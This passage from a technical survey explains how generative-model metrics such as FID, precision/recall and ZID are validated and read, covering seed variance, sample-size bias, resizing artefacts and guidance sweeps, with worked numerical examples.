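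Renz and colleagues recommended reporting the likelihood of held-out molecules where a model allows it. AddCarbon would fail that test because it gives zero probability to any molecule that is not one carbon away from a training example. The noise mixture would pass it, which is a good reason to report both kinds of score.

A deliberately bad generator can also show which of several metrics deserves more weight. *Molecular generation by Fast Assembly of (Deep)SMILES fragments* reports such a generator as a negative control beside its own method. The KL score fell only from 0.959 for the method to 0.855 for the control, while the FCD score fell from 0.814 to 0.397, so a developer would learn more from the FCD score.

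### Damaging real data on purpose

Developers can use absurd models to test a metric at the extremes. To find out whether it also responds to smaller faults, they can damage good data by known amounts and check that the score gets steadily worse. Heusel and colleagues did this for FID with blur, noise and other crude faults, and FID passed. Jayasumana and colleagues tried damage closer to the mistakes of modern generators. They used VQGAN, a network that encodes an image as a grid of tokens and can rebuild the image from them. Before rebuilding each image, they replaced each token with a random one with probability p, which garbles patches of the picture without making it uniformly noisy.

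With p at 0.2 the damage was obvious, yet FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. CMMD, the metric Jayasumana and colleagues proposed, correctly worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. The images damaged in this test came from a text-to-image model, but FID also improved over the first few levels of damage when the researchers distorted the reference photographs. They chose these tests to make the case for CMMD, so the results are better evidence against FID than for CMMD. The contrast with the earlier experiments suggests that the damage should resemble the errors of the models being compared.

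Damaging real images usually changes many properties at once. Räisä and colleagues instead built pairs of simple artificial distributions that differ in one known way, and wrote a program to check whether each metric responds correctly. They tested precision, recall and ten later metrics of the same type. Six of the twelve measure fidelity (how realistic the samples are) and six measure diversity. They did not test FID. For some of the checks, the table shows how many metrics behaved broadly as they should.

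| Difference between real and synthetic data | Fidelity metrics passing | Diversity metrics passing |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Shifted mean, plus one outlier | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Different standard deviation | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Nine of ten clusters fade out together | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| One wide cluster in place of two | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| One dimension differs among many identical ones | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
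| Whole numbers in place of continuous values | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The failure on a single differing dimension comes from using straight-line distances. The squared distance between two independent points from a standard bell curve in 1,000 dimensions averages 2,000 and typically varies by about 90 from pair to pair. Shifting one dimension by six standard deviations separates the two distributions almost completely, but it adds only 36 to the average. One badly wrong column in a set of patient records can therefore go undetected. The problem is probably less severe for images, where a visible fault tends to change many features at once. The failures on whole numbers are also milder than the table suggests, because most occurred only when the rounding was very fine.

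Changes to these metrics have tended to fix one fault and leave or create others. *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) showed that precision and recall could fail to detect that two distributions were identical and were sensitive to outliers, and it proposed density and coverage as replacements. In the checks of 2025, density and coverage both passed the outlier test that precision and recall failed. But density failed when clusters faded out together, which precision handled correctly, and coverage failed when standard deviations differed, which recall handled correctly.

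Some of the checks test whether a score can be interpreted on its own. Density should be close to 1 for a perfect generator, but in high dimensions it reached about 200 for some bad ones. An integrated α-precision of 0.5 was about the best attainable in 64 dimensions but a sign of bad data in fewer dimensions. Räisä and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve metrics can establish whether a model is good, as opposed to better than another.

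Scores also depend on the amount of data. None of the twelve metrics had settled by 1,000 data points when the real and synthetic sets grew together, and many were still changing at around 10,000. In *How Evaluation Choices Distort the Outcome of Generative Drug Discovery*, Özçelik and Grisoni (2025) analysed about a billion generated molecules and found that the number of molecules generated was a key confounder. A routine choice such as dropping incomplete records can therefore change a score even when the model stays the same.

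Räisä and colleagues defend such checks against the objection that nobody deploys a model of two bell curves. They argue that a metric that fails in simple settings is unlikely to work in complex ones, where several difficulties occur together. This is a reasonable warning, but it does not show how often a given failure affects a real comparison. They also accept that an imperfect metric can be useful, and they advise practitioners to find out which failures could arise in their data and avoid the metrics that suffer from them. Someone worried about outliers, for example, would avoid precision and recall.

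### Comparing the scores with people

When the purpose is to make realistic pictures, human judgement is the obvious standard. Jayasumana and colleagues asked people to compare two versions of Muse, a text-to-image model that refines each picture over a series of steps. One version ran all its steps and the other stopped early. Both used the same 1,633 prompts and random seeds, so the content of each pair matched and raters could concentrate on quality. Three people judged each pair. The full version won 92.5% of the comparisons and the shortened one 6.9%, but the shortened one had the better FID, 18.42 against 21.40. KID was also better for the shortened version, while CMMD was better for the full one, matching the raters' judgement. The test involved only two versions of one model, so it shows that FID can get an easy comparison wrong, but not how common such errors are.

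Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) covered far more models in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models trained on one of four collections: small pictures of objects, ImageNet photographs, faces or bedrooms. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 responses. In each trial, a participant saw one image and had to decide whether it was real or generated. A model's score was the human error rate, the share of images that participants classified wrongly.

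This design leaves little room for interpretation. Stein and colleagues criticised a contemporary study for asking untrained observers whether images were "photo-realistic", which people can understand in different ways. They also objected to showing sets of images side by side, because one bad image can determine how people judge the whole set.

On three of the four datasets, people mistook images from diffusion models for real ones significantly more often than images from any other type of model. On the fourth, which contained faces, diffusion models and GANs fooled people at similar rates. Yet FID often ranked GANs above diffusion models that people found more realistic. None of the 17 metrics studied correlated strongly with human judgement in its existing form.

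The features mattered more than the distance formula. Within a given feature space, the Fréchet and kernel distances produced nearly the same ranking. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, removed the disagreement with people. On photographs of faces, the details that most influenced FID usually lay outside the face, which helps explain why Inception features did so badly.

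Two features of the design affect how widely these results apply. The error rate measures only realism, so a model with little variety could do well. Stein and colleagues checked this with separate diversity measures and found that models trading variety for realism did not explain the disagreement. They also chose the checkpoint and settings with the lowest FID for every model. This is common practice, but it means the study compared models that their developers had already selected on FID, and a weaker correlation is expected among such models.

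The study's ranking of models is now mainly of historical interest, because it excluded models trained on any outside data, and developers of general-purpose image generators have moved to text-to-image systems trained on much larger collections of captioned images. The study's finding about Inception features still matters wherever people report FID.

### Comparing the scores with the task

Some generated images are meant for training other models, so Ravuri and Vinyals instead judged images by how well they served that purpose. They replaced every photograph in the ImageNet training set with a generated image of the same class, trained a classifier on the result, and tested it on real photographs. At 256 by 256 pixels, they mainly compared BigGAN-deep, a leading GAN of the time, with VQ-VAE-2, a model trained on a likelihood-based loss. BigGAN-deep has a truncation setting that limits extreme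 values in its random input. Low settings give cleaner but less varied images.

| Images used to train the classifier | FID | Inception Score | Accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 2.47 | 332 | 73.1% |
| Real photographs encoded and rebuilt by VQ-VAE-2 | 8.69 | 204 | 69.9% |
| VQ-VAE-2 samples | 38.05 | 43 | 54.8% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 0.2 | 20.75 | 339 | 5.1% |
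| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.0 | 7.42 | 215 | 39.1% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 1.5 | 11.78 | 109 | 42.7% |
| BigGAN-deep, truncation 2.0 | 28.67 | 50 | 41.0% |

VQ-VAE-2 has by far the worst FID in the table, yet a classifier trained on its samples beats every classifier trained on BigGAN-deep images. The reconstructed photographs look almost identical to the originals and are nearly as useful for training, but their FID is worse than that of BigGAN-deep at truncation 1.0. The Inception Score does worst, ranking BigGAN-deep at truncation 0.2 above real photographs even though a classifier trained on those BigGAN-deep images has an accuracy of 5.1%.

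Across the eight truncation settings that Ravuri and Vinyals tried, FID had a correlation of just 0.16 with accuracy, whereas a useful metric would have a strongly negative correlation. This understates how useful FID was for tuning. A developer who chose the setting with the lowest FID would have got 39.1% accuracy, only 3.6 points below the best setting. Using FID to choose between BigGAN-deep and VQ-VAE-2 would have lost about 16 points of accuracy, because BigGAN-deep at truncation 1.0 has the lower FID. When choosing among candidates, the quality lost by following the metric is often more informative than the correlation.

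The results also depended on how the classifier used the images. When Ravuri and Vinyals added generated images to the real training set instead of replacing it, the ranking of the models changed. BigGAN-deep images with low truncation, which were almost useless on their own, raised top-5 accuracy (the share of photographs whose true class is among the classifier's five best guesses) by about 0.2 percentage points from 92.97%. VQ-VAE-2 images did less well. A metric validated for replacing data may therefore be the wrong one for extending it. Likelihood-based models did not always do better than GANs, either. On a dataset of much smaller images, two GANs led to accuracies of 72% and 76%, while PixelCNN, a likelihood-based model, led to only 64%.

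Newer GANs and, above all, diffusion models have since replaced BigGAN-deep and VQ-VAE-2. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Note on Evaluating Generative Models with Fréchet Inception Distance*, repeated the comparison with these newer types on retinal images. Their first task was to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in retinal photographs. The training set had 78,537 images without referable glaucoma and only 2,616 with it, so they generated 75,921 more images with it to balance the classes.

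The generators were ten checkpoints of StyleGAN3 and seven versions of a diffusion model called Medfusion with different numbers of sampling steps. The second task was to outline three layers in cross-sectional scans of the retina, using synthetic scans from seven versions of another diffusion model. For each of the 24 generators, Wu and colleagues computed seven metrics and trained two networks on the relevant task.

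As StyleGAN3 trained, its FID fell from 176 to 17, but the glaucoma classifiers tended to get worse. Wu and colleagues measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order. Ten checkpoints form 45 pairs, and the reported τ of 0.69 means that in 38 of them the checkpoint with the lower FID led to the worse classifier. The other six metrics did as badly or nearly as badly, including one that uses DINOv2, the network that had made scores agree with human judgement, and one that uses a network trained specifically on retinal images.

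The diffusion results are less clear. FID gave the better score to the more useful generator in about 13 of 21 pairs for glaucoma and 12 of 21 for the layers, little better than chance. With only seven generators, a metric would need to rank 18 of the 21 pairs correctly to reach the usual level of statistical significance, so these experiments could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The layer task also had just 50 test scans, too few for a stable FID. Even the StyleGAN3 result is closer to one observation than to ten, because it comes from successive checkpoints of a single model.

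Wu and colleagues do not claim to know why better scores went with worse classifiers. They suggest that later checkpoints may have produced less variety or too few difficult cases, or that some images may not have matched their labels. A classifier may also learn to separate crude fakes from real photographs, so that bad synthetic images do little harm, while convincing images with too little variety distort what it learns.

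The seven metrics agreed closely with one another, with τ above 0.5 in 62 of 63 pairwise comparisons. But they were wrong in the same way, which only training on the images revealed. A developer who had computed all seven might have mistaken their agreement for confirmation.

### Where FID does track quality

FID has been more reliable when the differences in visible quality are large. It passes the tests with blur and noise, and it also tracks image quality through most of the 100 steps in which Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, turns noise into an image. When Jayasumana and colleagues scored the images during these steps, both FID and CMMD improved steadily through the early ones, where anyone can see the picture getting better. The two metrics diverged only near the end, when CMMD continued to improve and FID got worse over the last two steps. Ravuri and Vinyals also mention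 earlier work on smaller GANs in which FID improved along with the accuracy of classifiers trained on the images.

A failed test of normality is not enough to discredit FID. The Fréchet formula is exact for normal distributions, but Wu and colleagues point out that it also holds within any family of elliptically contoured distributions, which are bell-like shapes that may have heavier or lighter tails. Features that fall into separate clusters are outside these families, so the example of the four separating clouds still holds.

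As in the earlier example of 100 models, errors of the same size matter more when the candidates are close in quality. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between score and quality is σQ/√(σQ² + σE²). With an error variance of 1, the correlation is 0.95 for models whose quality has a variance of 9, but 0.45 for a few leading models whose quality has a variance of 0.25. A high correlation in a study that ranges from noise to finished pictures is therefore little help to a developer choosing between two finished models. The developer needs a study of models about as good as those two.

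## Checking that a gap between scores exceeds chance

A metric that suits the purpose can still rank two models in the wrong order by chance. Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and the finished model turns random numbers into images. The score therefore depends on the seeds, the starting values for generating these random numbers. Developers need to know how much the score varies when only the seeds change before they credit a lower FID to a better method.

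### Training the same model 25 times

Few researchers had measured how much scores vary between training runs of modern image generators, because doing so takes many expensive trainings. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, used about 100,000 GPU-hours to measure it. They used SiT, a family of models closely related to diffusion models. In the main experiment, they trained one SiT model 25 times on ImageNet photographs, with different seeds each time. They then generated ten sets of 50,000 images from each trained network and computed the FID of every set.

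The scores averaged 34.74, which is high partly because the models ran without guidance, a sampling setting that strengthens the match between an image and its label but usually reduces variety. Scores from the same network had a standard deviation of 0.137. The averages of the 25 networks had a standard deviation of 0.438, 3.2 times as large. The best of the 250 scores was 33.59 and the worst 35.69, so the seeds alone produced a gap of 2.10.

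When papers give error bars for FID, the bars usually come from generating new images with one trained network. They reflect the 0.137 but not the 0.438, however many images the developer generates.

Dufour and colleagues also varied one source of randomness at a time. SiT training adds fresh noise to the images at every step, and varying that noise gave a standard deviation of 0.336, compared with 0.294 for the initial weights and 0.221 for the order of the examples. Fixing the initial weights would therefore remove only part of the spread. There is also little point in searching for good initial weights. When they combined ten sets of weights with 15 choices of data order and noise, the set with the best average came first in only five of the 15.

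The spread was roughly proportional to the score. In the main experiment it was 1.26% of the mean FID. Dufour and colleagues then trained SiT models of four sizes for 2 million steps and measured the spread at 76 combinations of size and training length. It ranged from 0.74% to 2.06%, with a median of 1.30%. The spread was not reliably smaller for larger models. At the end of training, it was 0.74% for the smallest model and 1.72% for the second largest, so a developer who estimates a large model's spread from runs of a small one may understate it by half.

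Differences of this size can look like real progress. For the largest model, the luckiest run reached the unluckiest run's final FID in about half the training steps. If a paper compares one run of each method and reports 30% faster training, the speedup may be due entirely to the random seeds.

Dufour and colleagues searched for the guidance strength with the lowest FID, separately for each of the 250 combinations of network and sampling seed. This tuning lowered the mean FID to 7.42 and the spread between networks to 0.67% of the mean. It also changed the order of the networks, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between their scores before and after tuning, and 8 of the 25 networks moved by at least five places. A developer who picks a network by its FID without guidance may therefore not get the best one for use with guidance. The spread fell only for FID. With DINOv2 features in place of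 Inception features, the spread of the Fréchet distance was 0.86% before tuning and 0.94% after.

For recall, the standard deviation between networks was only 0.28 times the standard deviation between samplings. Recall depends on spheres around the generated images, and each new sampling moves all of them. Generating new images from a single network gives a reasonable error bar for recall, but not for FID.

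### How large a gap has to be

These measurements allow a simple calculation. Suppose a method has a mean FID of F, and the standard deviation between trainings is 1.3% of F. The average over n independently trained models then has a standard deviation of 0.013F/√n, and its 95% uncertainty is

±1.96 × 0.013F/√n

At an FID of 15, the standard deviation is 0.195, so a single run's score has a 95% margin of error of ±0.38. When two methods are compared, the variances of their scores add, so the standard deviation of the difference is √2 times as large. The gap must exceed 1.96 × √2 × 0.195 = 0.54 to be significant at the 95% level.

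| Trainings of each method | Uncertainty of each average | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±0.38 | 0.54 |
| 3 | ±0.22 | 0.31 |
| 5 | ±0.17 | 0.24 |
| 10 | ±0.12 | 0.17 |
| 25 | ±0.08 | 0.11 |

According to Dufour and colleagues, published methods routinely differ by 0.1 in FID. Confirming a gap that small at an FID of 15 would require training each method about 30 times.

Dufour and colleagues advise treating gaps below about 2% as inconclusive. This rule is too lenient for single runs, because two trainings of the same method would differ by more than 2% about 28% of the time. The 0.54 in the table is 3.6% of the score, in line with the stricter limit of 3–4% that they give elsewhere in the paper.

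A gap below the threshold does not show that two methods are equally good. If the true difference were equal to the threshold of 0.54, a comparison of single runs would miss it half the time. The true difference would have to be about 0.77 for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, that their scores are normally distributed and that both methods have the same spread. The SiT scores looked roughly normal, but equal spread is doubtful when the methods differ a lot. The table also treats the 1.3% as known. A developer who estimates the spread from three runs of each method should replace 1.96 with 2.78, the value from the t distribution, which raises the required gap from 0.31 to 0.44.

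The 1.3% may not hold for other kinds of model, either. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) trained the face generator StyleGAN2 three times on each of four versions of a dataset and reported spreads of 2% to 4% of the FID. Three runs give only a rough estimate, but at 4% the gap needed between two single runs at an FID of 15 would be about 1.7.

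All these figures apply to claims about a method, which someone else would have to train again. A developer choosing between two existing networks only needs to know which is better, even if it is better because of a lucky training run, so only sampling noise matters. In the SiT experiment that noise was about 0.4% of the score, so at an FID of 15 a gap of 0.17 would be enough to choose between two networks.

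### Bias from a limited number of images

Averaging many scores reduces luck, but it cannot remove an error that shifts every score in the same direction. FID has such an error because its means and covariances come from a limited number of images. The average feature vector of N generated images differs from the model's true average by a random amount, and any such difference adds to the squared distance:

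expected ||μr − μ̂g||² = ||μr − μg||² + Tr(Σg)/N

Here μ̂g is the average over the N images. The extra term is larger for a generator with more varied features. The covariance part of the formula has a bias of its own. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the total is close to

expected FID from N images = FID∞ + K/N

where FID∞ is the score from unlimited images and K depends on the generator. The bias can be substantial even at the customary 50,000 images. *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* (2026) estimated a K of 28,652 for one released ImageNet model, whose FID of 5.20 would fall to 4.63 with unlimited images.

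If K were the same for every generator, the bias would not affect rankings, but it can when K differs. In an invented example, model A has an FID∞ of 5.0 and a K of 30,000, while model B has an FID∞ of 5.2 and a K of 15,000.

| Generated images | FID of model A | FID of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.0 | 6.7 |
| 50,000 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| 75,000 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Unlimited | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Model A is better, but at 50,000 images it has the worse expected score, and repeating the evaluation with new sets of 50,000 would only make the wrong order look more certain. Chong and Forsyth found this reversal in practice between two GANs with the same architecture that they had trained separately.

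Their remedy takes little computation. They generate 50,000 images, compute FID on subsets of various sizes from 5,000 upwards, plot the scores against 1/N, where N is the subset size, and extend the fitted line to 1/N = 0. When they tested the method by using 50,000 images to predict the FID at 100,000, the predictions were accurate. They conclude that nobody should compare generators at a fixed number of images.

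More recent evidence suggests that this advice is too strict when the gaps are large. Khan (2026), in *Is Monotonic Sampling Necessary in Diffusion Models?*, scored eight sampler settings of one pretrained diffusion model with both 25,000 and 50,000 images. The smaller sample raised FID by 0.66 on average but did not change the settings' ranking. The increase ranged from 0.35 to 0.82, so the bias differed between settings, although sampling noise may explain some of the variation. The ranking stayed the same because the FIDs ran from 15 to 59 and even the closest two were 0.52 apart at 50,000 images, but two settings only 0.2 apart could have changed places.

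The choice of class labels also affects the bias. Some researchers draw 50,000 labels at random, while others generate exactly 50 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Random labels make some classes too common by chance, which adds to K. For the model with an FID of 5.20, *Same Tokenizer, Better Tokens* estimated that random labels would raise K to 34,131, adding 0.11 to FID at 50,000 images. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) puts the advantage of balanced labels at about 0.1 and notes that many papers do not state which kind they used. *AlphaFlow* (2025) found that balanced labels reduced FID by up to 10% but barely changed two Fréchet distances in other feature spaces. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) warns that such details matter more as scores improve. A difference of 0.11 is 2% of an FID of 5 but 7% of an FID of 1.5.

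Sample size can distort molecule scores even more. Özçelik and Grisoni trained generators on sets of 320 molecules known to act on one of three proteins, then computed the FCD, the molecular counterpart of FID, between each set and the generated molecules. FCD fell as they generated more molecules and levelled off only above 10,000, more than the 1,000 or 10,000 that studies typically generate. For each protein, they also scored 128 known molecules that act on it and up to 1,280 that do not. The inactive molecules had the better FCD for two of the three proteins because there were about ten times as many of them.

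Uniqueness falls as the number of generated molecules grows, because repeats become more common. The ranking of generators by uniqueness can also change with that number. Özçelik and Grisoni recommend comparing sets of equal size and reporting how FCD changes with the number of molecules.

### Resizing and compression

Two teams can also get different FIDs from the same images if their code resizes them differently. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, so FID code resizes every image first. When a program shrinks an image, it has to average over an area that grows with the amount of shrinking, or fine detail such as hair turns into false patterns (aliasing). Parmar and colleagues found that widely used FID code for PyTorch and TensorFlow did not adjust this area.

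"On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation" reports an FID of 4.36 between two copies of the same real face photographs, one shrunk with proper averaging and the other with the PyTorch code. This is more than the FID of 2.98 between real faces and StyleGAN2's generated ones when both sets were shrunk properly. Shrinking only the real faces properly and using the PyTorch code for the generated ones raised StyleGAN2's FID to 7.45. Such a mismatch can easily arise when a team downloads precomputed statistics for the real images. Using the PyTorch code for both sets gave 2.75, so consistency removes most of the error within a comparison, but not all of it, because the choice of resizing code sometimes changed which model or checkpoint scored best.

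File formats affect scores too. When Parmar and colleagues saved real faces as JPEG files at a common default quality, the FID between these and lossless copies was about 21, although the images looked the same. Compression can also improve a score. They trained StyleGAN2 on church photographs that the dataset's creators had stored as JPEG files. Its FID was 4.00 when they saved its images losslessly and 3.48 when they compressed them slightly. This 13% improvement, with no change to the generator, is ten times the typical spread between SiT trainings.

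### What to report with a score

A reader can judge a gap between two scores only if each report describes how its team generated, processed and scored the images. The appendix of *Improved Training of Strong Stochastic Flow Maps* (2026) is a good example, and the table shows some of the details it gives for its ImageNet evaluation.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Number of images and choice of labels | 50,000 images, 50 for each class, from a fixed set of seeds |
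| Sampler | Euler–Maruyama steps on an even time grid (for the baseline model) |
| Guidance | Strength 2.0, applied only from time 0 to 0.7 (for the baseline model) |
| Feature network and code | Inception features from the torch-fidelity library |
| Reference images | Standard ImageNet statistics for 256 by 256 pixels |
| Resizing | Antialiased bicubic, to 224 by 224 pixels (for DINOv2 features) |

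The report should also give the file format of the images and explain how the team chose the guidance strength, since tuning it for the lowest FID makes the metric a target. If the team sampled each network several times, readers need to know whether the score is the average or the best. In the SiT experiment, the average and best scores often ranked different networks first.

The most important figures for a claim about a method are the number of independent trainings and the mean and standard deviation of their scores. A team that can train only once should say so and compare its gap with the spread others have measured for similar models. Teams should also report failed runs. At the highest learning rate Dufour and colleagues tried, 3 of the 10 trainings of the smallest SiT model failed, with final FIDs above 300. Averaging only the other seven would make that setting look much safer than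 it is.

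## Reading a score to find what is wrong

A gap in scores that exceeds chance shows that two models differ, but not how. In their 2022 critique, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still trusted FID for detecting failed training, tracking a single run and comparing values of one setting, all cases where the developer already knows what changed between the two scores. They trusted it less for comparing different architectures or training setups, especially if one of the models includes a network pretrained on ImageNet.

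Even in a sweep, FID can get worse while the individual pictures improve. Changing guidance or the number of sampling steps, two of the most common settings in diffusion models, can have this effect. To interpret such a result, a developer has to know which differences between real and generated images affect the score.

### Which parts of an image affect FID

A single image has no FID, because the formula needs the means and covariances of a large set. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues therefore computed those statistics for 49,999 generated images and then added one more. They calculated how strongly FID would respond to small changes in the network's activity at each point of an 8 by 8 grid over the added image. They then enlarged the grid to the size of the image to make a heatmap of the regions FID is most sensitive to.

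In the heatmaps for generated faces, the brightest regions usually lay outside the face. ImageNet has no class for people or faces, so Inception assigns these pictures to classes such as "seat belt", "bow tie" or "mortarboard", and the bright region coincided with that object. ImageNet does have several classes of cat, and in the heatmaps for generated cats, the bright regions were mostly on the animal, and some were on background objects such as a washbasin. As a check, the researchers added noise to either the more important or the less important half of each image's pixels. FID rose more when the noise was in the more important half.

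FID compares images using features taken one linear layer before a network's ImageNet class scores, so it depends heavily on whether the real and generated images contain the same mix of ImageNet classes. Selecting generated images to match the real mix can lower FID without making the pictures visibly better. If a face generator's FID rises, the cause is as likely to be objects from ImageNet classes, such as seat belts and bow ties, as the faces themselves.

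Kabra and Balakrishnan (2024) measured these sensitivities one at a time in *F?D*. They made 1,427 synthetic faces and, for each of eight attributes, copies that differed, as far as possible, only in that attribute, such as a hat, longer hair or a frown. They then computed the Fréchet distance between sets with different shares of altered faces, using features from six networks. In a second test, they blurred one region at a time in real photographs.

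With Inception features, hats changed the distance a lot, frowns and wrinkles changed it little, and blurring the eyes barely changed it. Features from a network trained on faces did not always help. One trained to classify race, age and gender was very sensitive to hair length but did not detect blurred eyes and mouths, which a network trained to recognise individuals did detect. Only CLIP's features responded to every attribute and every blurred region in the study. A developer who cares about one detail can run the same test with little effort, by degrading that detail in real images and checking whether the score changes.

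### Separating realism from variety

Precision and recall give a broader breakdown. In 2019, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed that this breakdown is useful, using four setups of the face generator StyleGAN with different training times and truncation.

| Setup | Images | Precision | Recall | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Clean but very alike | High | Low | Poor |
| B | Good, with more variety | Somewhat lower | Higher | About the same as D |
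| C | More varied, some faces distorted | Lower | Higher still | Best |
| D | As varied as C, nearly all of low quality | Much lower | About the same as C | About the same as B |

Judged by FID alone, B and D are equally good, but it is hard to think of a use for which D would be the better choice. A generator can also have a good FID and still lack variety. BigGAN's pictures of lemons and broccoli had quite good FIDs but very low recall. Real pictures of lemons vary little, so missing much of that variation adds little to the FID.

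In both recall and coverage, the proportion of real images with at least one generated image nearby, a few generated images can make many real ones count as covered. *CADMA* (2026) corrects this by pairing real images with generated images in their neighbourhoods. It finds the largest possible number of pairs, using each image at most once.

Suppose 100 real images form two groups of 50, and a generator puts 95 of its 100 images in the first group and 5 in the second. If each neighbourhood spans its whole group, coverage is 100%. Matching real and generated images one-to-one within each group gives 50 pairs in the first and 5 in the second, so corrected coverage is 55%. The 45 real images left without a partner give a score of 45% for mode dropping (regions with too few generated images), and the 45 surplus generated images give 45% for mode collapse (regions with too many). If those 45 generated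 images were instead noise far from any real image, the dropping score would stay at 45% but the collapse score would be zero, so the developer could tell repetition from noise.

A group with no generated images lowers the corrected coverage but does not count towards the dropping score, so the three figures should be read together. In four tests with a known right answer, the corrected coverage had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.209 for ordinary coverage and 0.213 for recall. Another recent correction did almost as well, with an error of 0.035. The tests involved exactly the kinds of imbalance that the corrected coverage addresses.

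Precision and recall were originally defined as a curve, but most researchers report only two numbers. *A New Perspective on Precision and Recall for Generative Models* (2025) argues that the whole curve captures differences between distributions that its two extreme values miss. To detect missing or invented clusters, Räisä and colleagues recommend using precision together with probabilistic versions of precision and recall. They advise computing all suitable metrics to see whether they lead to the same conclusion.

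### Reading a guidance sweep

Guidance changes realism and variety at once, so a single score can easily mislead. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the usual method, FID was best at a strength of 0.1 or 0.3 and the Inception Score at 4 or more. A developer tuning on one metric would end up with a very different model from a developer tuning on the other. (On that paper's scale 0 means no guidance. The figures below use the now more common scale, on which 1 means none.)

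Chen ran a sweep on DiT, a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using 500 generated and 500 real images for each of six classes. The problem is especially clear in one class.

| Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 121.0 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 76.4 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 92.0 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 121.3 | 0.77 | 0.11 |

All the FIDs are high because the samples are small. The first and last are almost equal, but the model needs more guidance in the first case and less in the last. Without guidance, 59% of the images fall outside the region of realistic ones. At a guidance strength of 8, most images are realistic, but they cover only 11% of the real ones.

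The table also shows that precision and recall both fall when guidance strength rises from 4 to 8, so the extra guidance reduces variety without improving realism. Precision peaked at a strength of 2 in three of the six classes, at 4 in two and at 8 in one. A developer who assumes that more guidance always improves realism could set it well above the useful range.

Within that range, the best strength depends on the purpose. For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) found that raising the strength above 2 improved precision but worsened recall and FID. A user who wants one good picture may prefer the higher setting, while someone generating training data probably would not.

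The guidance strength that appears best also depends on the feature space. *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality* (2024) applied guidance during only some of the sampling steps. For one model, FID was best at a strength of 2.5, but the Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features was best at 4.0. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) compared three guidance methods, and all three used much more guidance at their best DINOv2 distance than at their best FID. Before concluding that a model has too much guidance, a developer should repeat the sweep with other features.

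### Too little variety or too much

FID has no sign, so it cannot show on which side of the best setting a model lies. Chen's ZID adds one. The method starts from the similarities between pairs of images. Let U_real be the total similarity of all pairs of real images, and U_gen the same total for an equal number of generated images. ZID uses their sum and their difference:

W = U_real + U_gen (up to a constant factor)

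D = U_real − U_gen

W is high when the generated images are shifted away from the real ones, because the images within each set then resemble one another more than images in a random mixture of the two sets do. If the generated images are too alike, U_gen exceeds U_real and D is negative. If they are too scattered, D is positive.

To find out how large W and D would be by chance, ZID pools the images and compares the observed values with those expected if the labels "real" and "generated" were random. It does this for three measures of similarity, which gives six standardised values, and combines them into one score. A permutation test then shuffles the labels, typically 499 times, and recomputes the score after each shuffle:

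p = (1 + number of shuffles with a score at least as high) / (1 + number of shuffles)

The smallest possible p-value with 499 shuffles is 0.002. When Chen compared two sets of real images at the 5% significance level, the test wrongly reported a difference in 4.8% of cases, close to the expected 5%.

In the DiT sweep, the sign was positive without guidance and negative at guidance strengths of 2, 4 and 8 for all six classes. FID was lowest at 2 in every class, but the negative sign there shows that the images already had too little variety. The p-value was less informative because it was 0.002 in all 24 comparisons. With enough images, a test for exact equality rejects any imperfect generator. The ZID score did not settle which setting to use either, because in two classes it was better without guidance than at a strength of 2, while FID was better at 2.

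Sometimes ZID gives no sign, either because the difference in variety is not significant or because the similarity measures disagree. For a small diffusion model, the sign indicated too little variety at 5 sampling steps but was undefined at 15 and 25. Chen's optimised noise images also gave conflicting signs, although their score clearly separated them from photographs. A conflict can mean that the images vary too much at one scale and too little at another. A developer could check this by looking at each image's nearest neighbours.

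Chen also tested ZID on eight kinds of artificial difference between sets of real features. ZID detected each kind at least 70% of the time, which none of the 12 outside methods did. Several of them were better at one particular kind, such as KID at detecting a shift in the mean. ZID is therefore most useful when the developer does not know what sort of fault to expect. Its scores are comparable only between tests that use the same number of images and the same features.

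### Splitting the Fréchet distance by direction

The breakdowns so far use fixed categories such as realism and variety. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, let the data determine the categories. Behind the Fréchet formula lies the cheapest plan for moving one normal distribution onto another. If that plan moves a real point x to T(x), then

FD = average of ||x − T(x)||²

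Their directional Fréchet distance counts only the movement along a chosen direction, given by a vector w of length 1:

FD(w) = average of (wᵀ(x − T(x)))² = wᵀMw

Here M is the average of the matrix (x − T(x))(x − T(x))ᵀ. By Pythagoras' theorem, the values of FD(w) for a full set of perpendicular directions w add up to FD.

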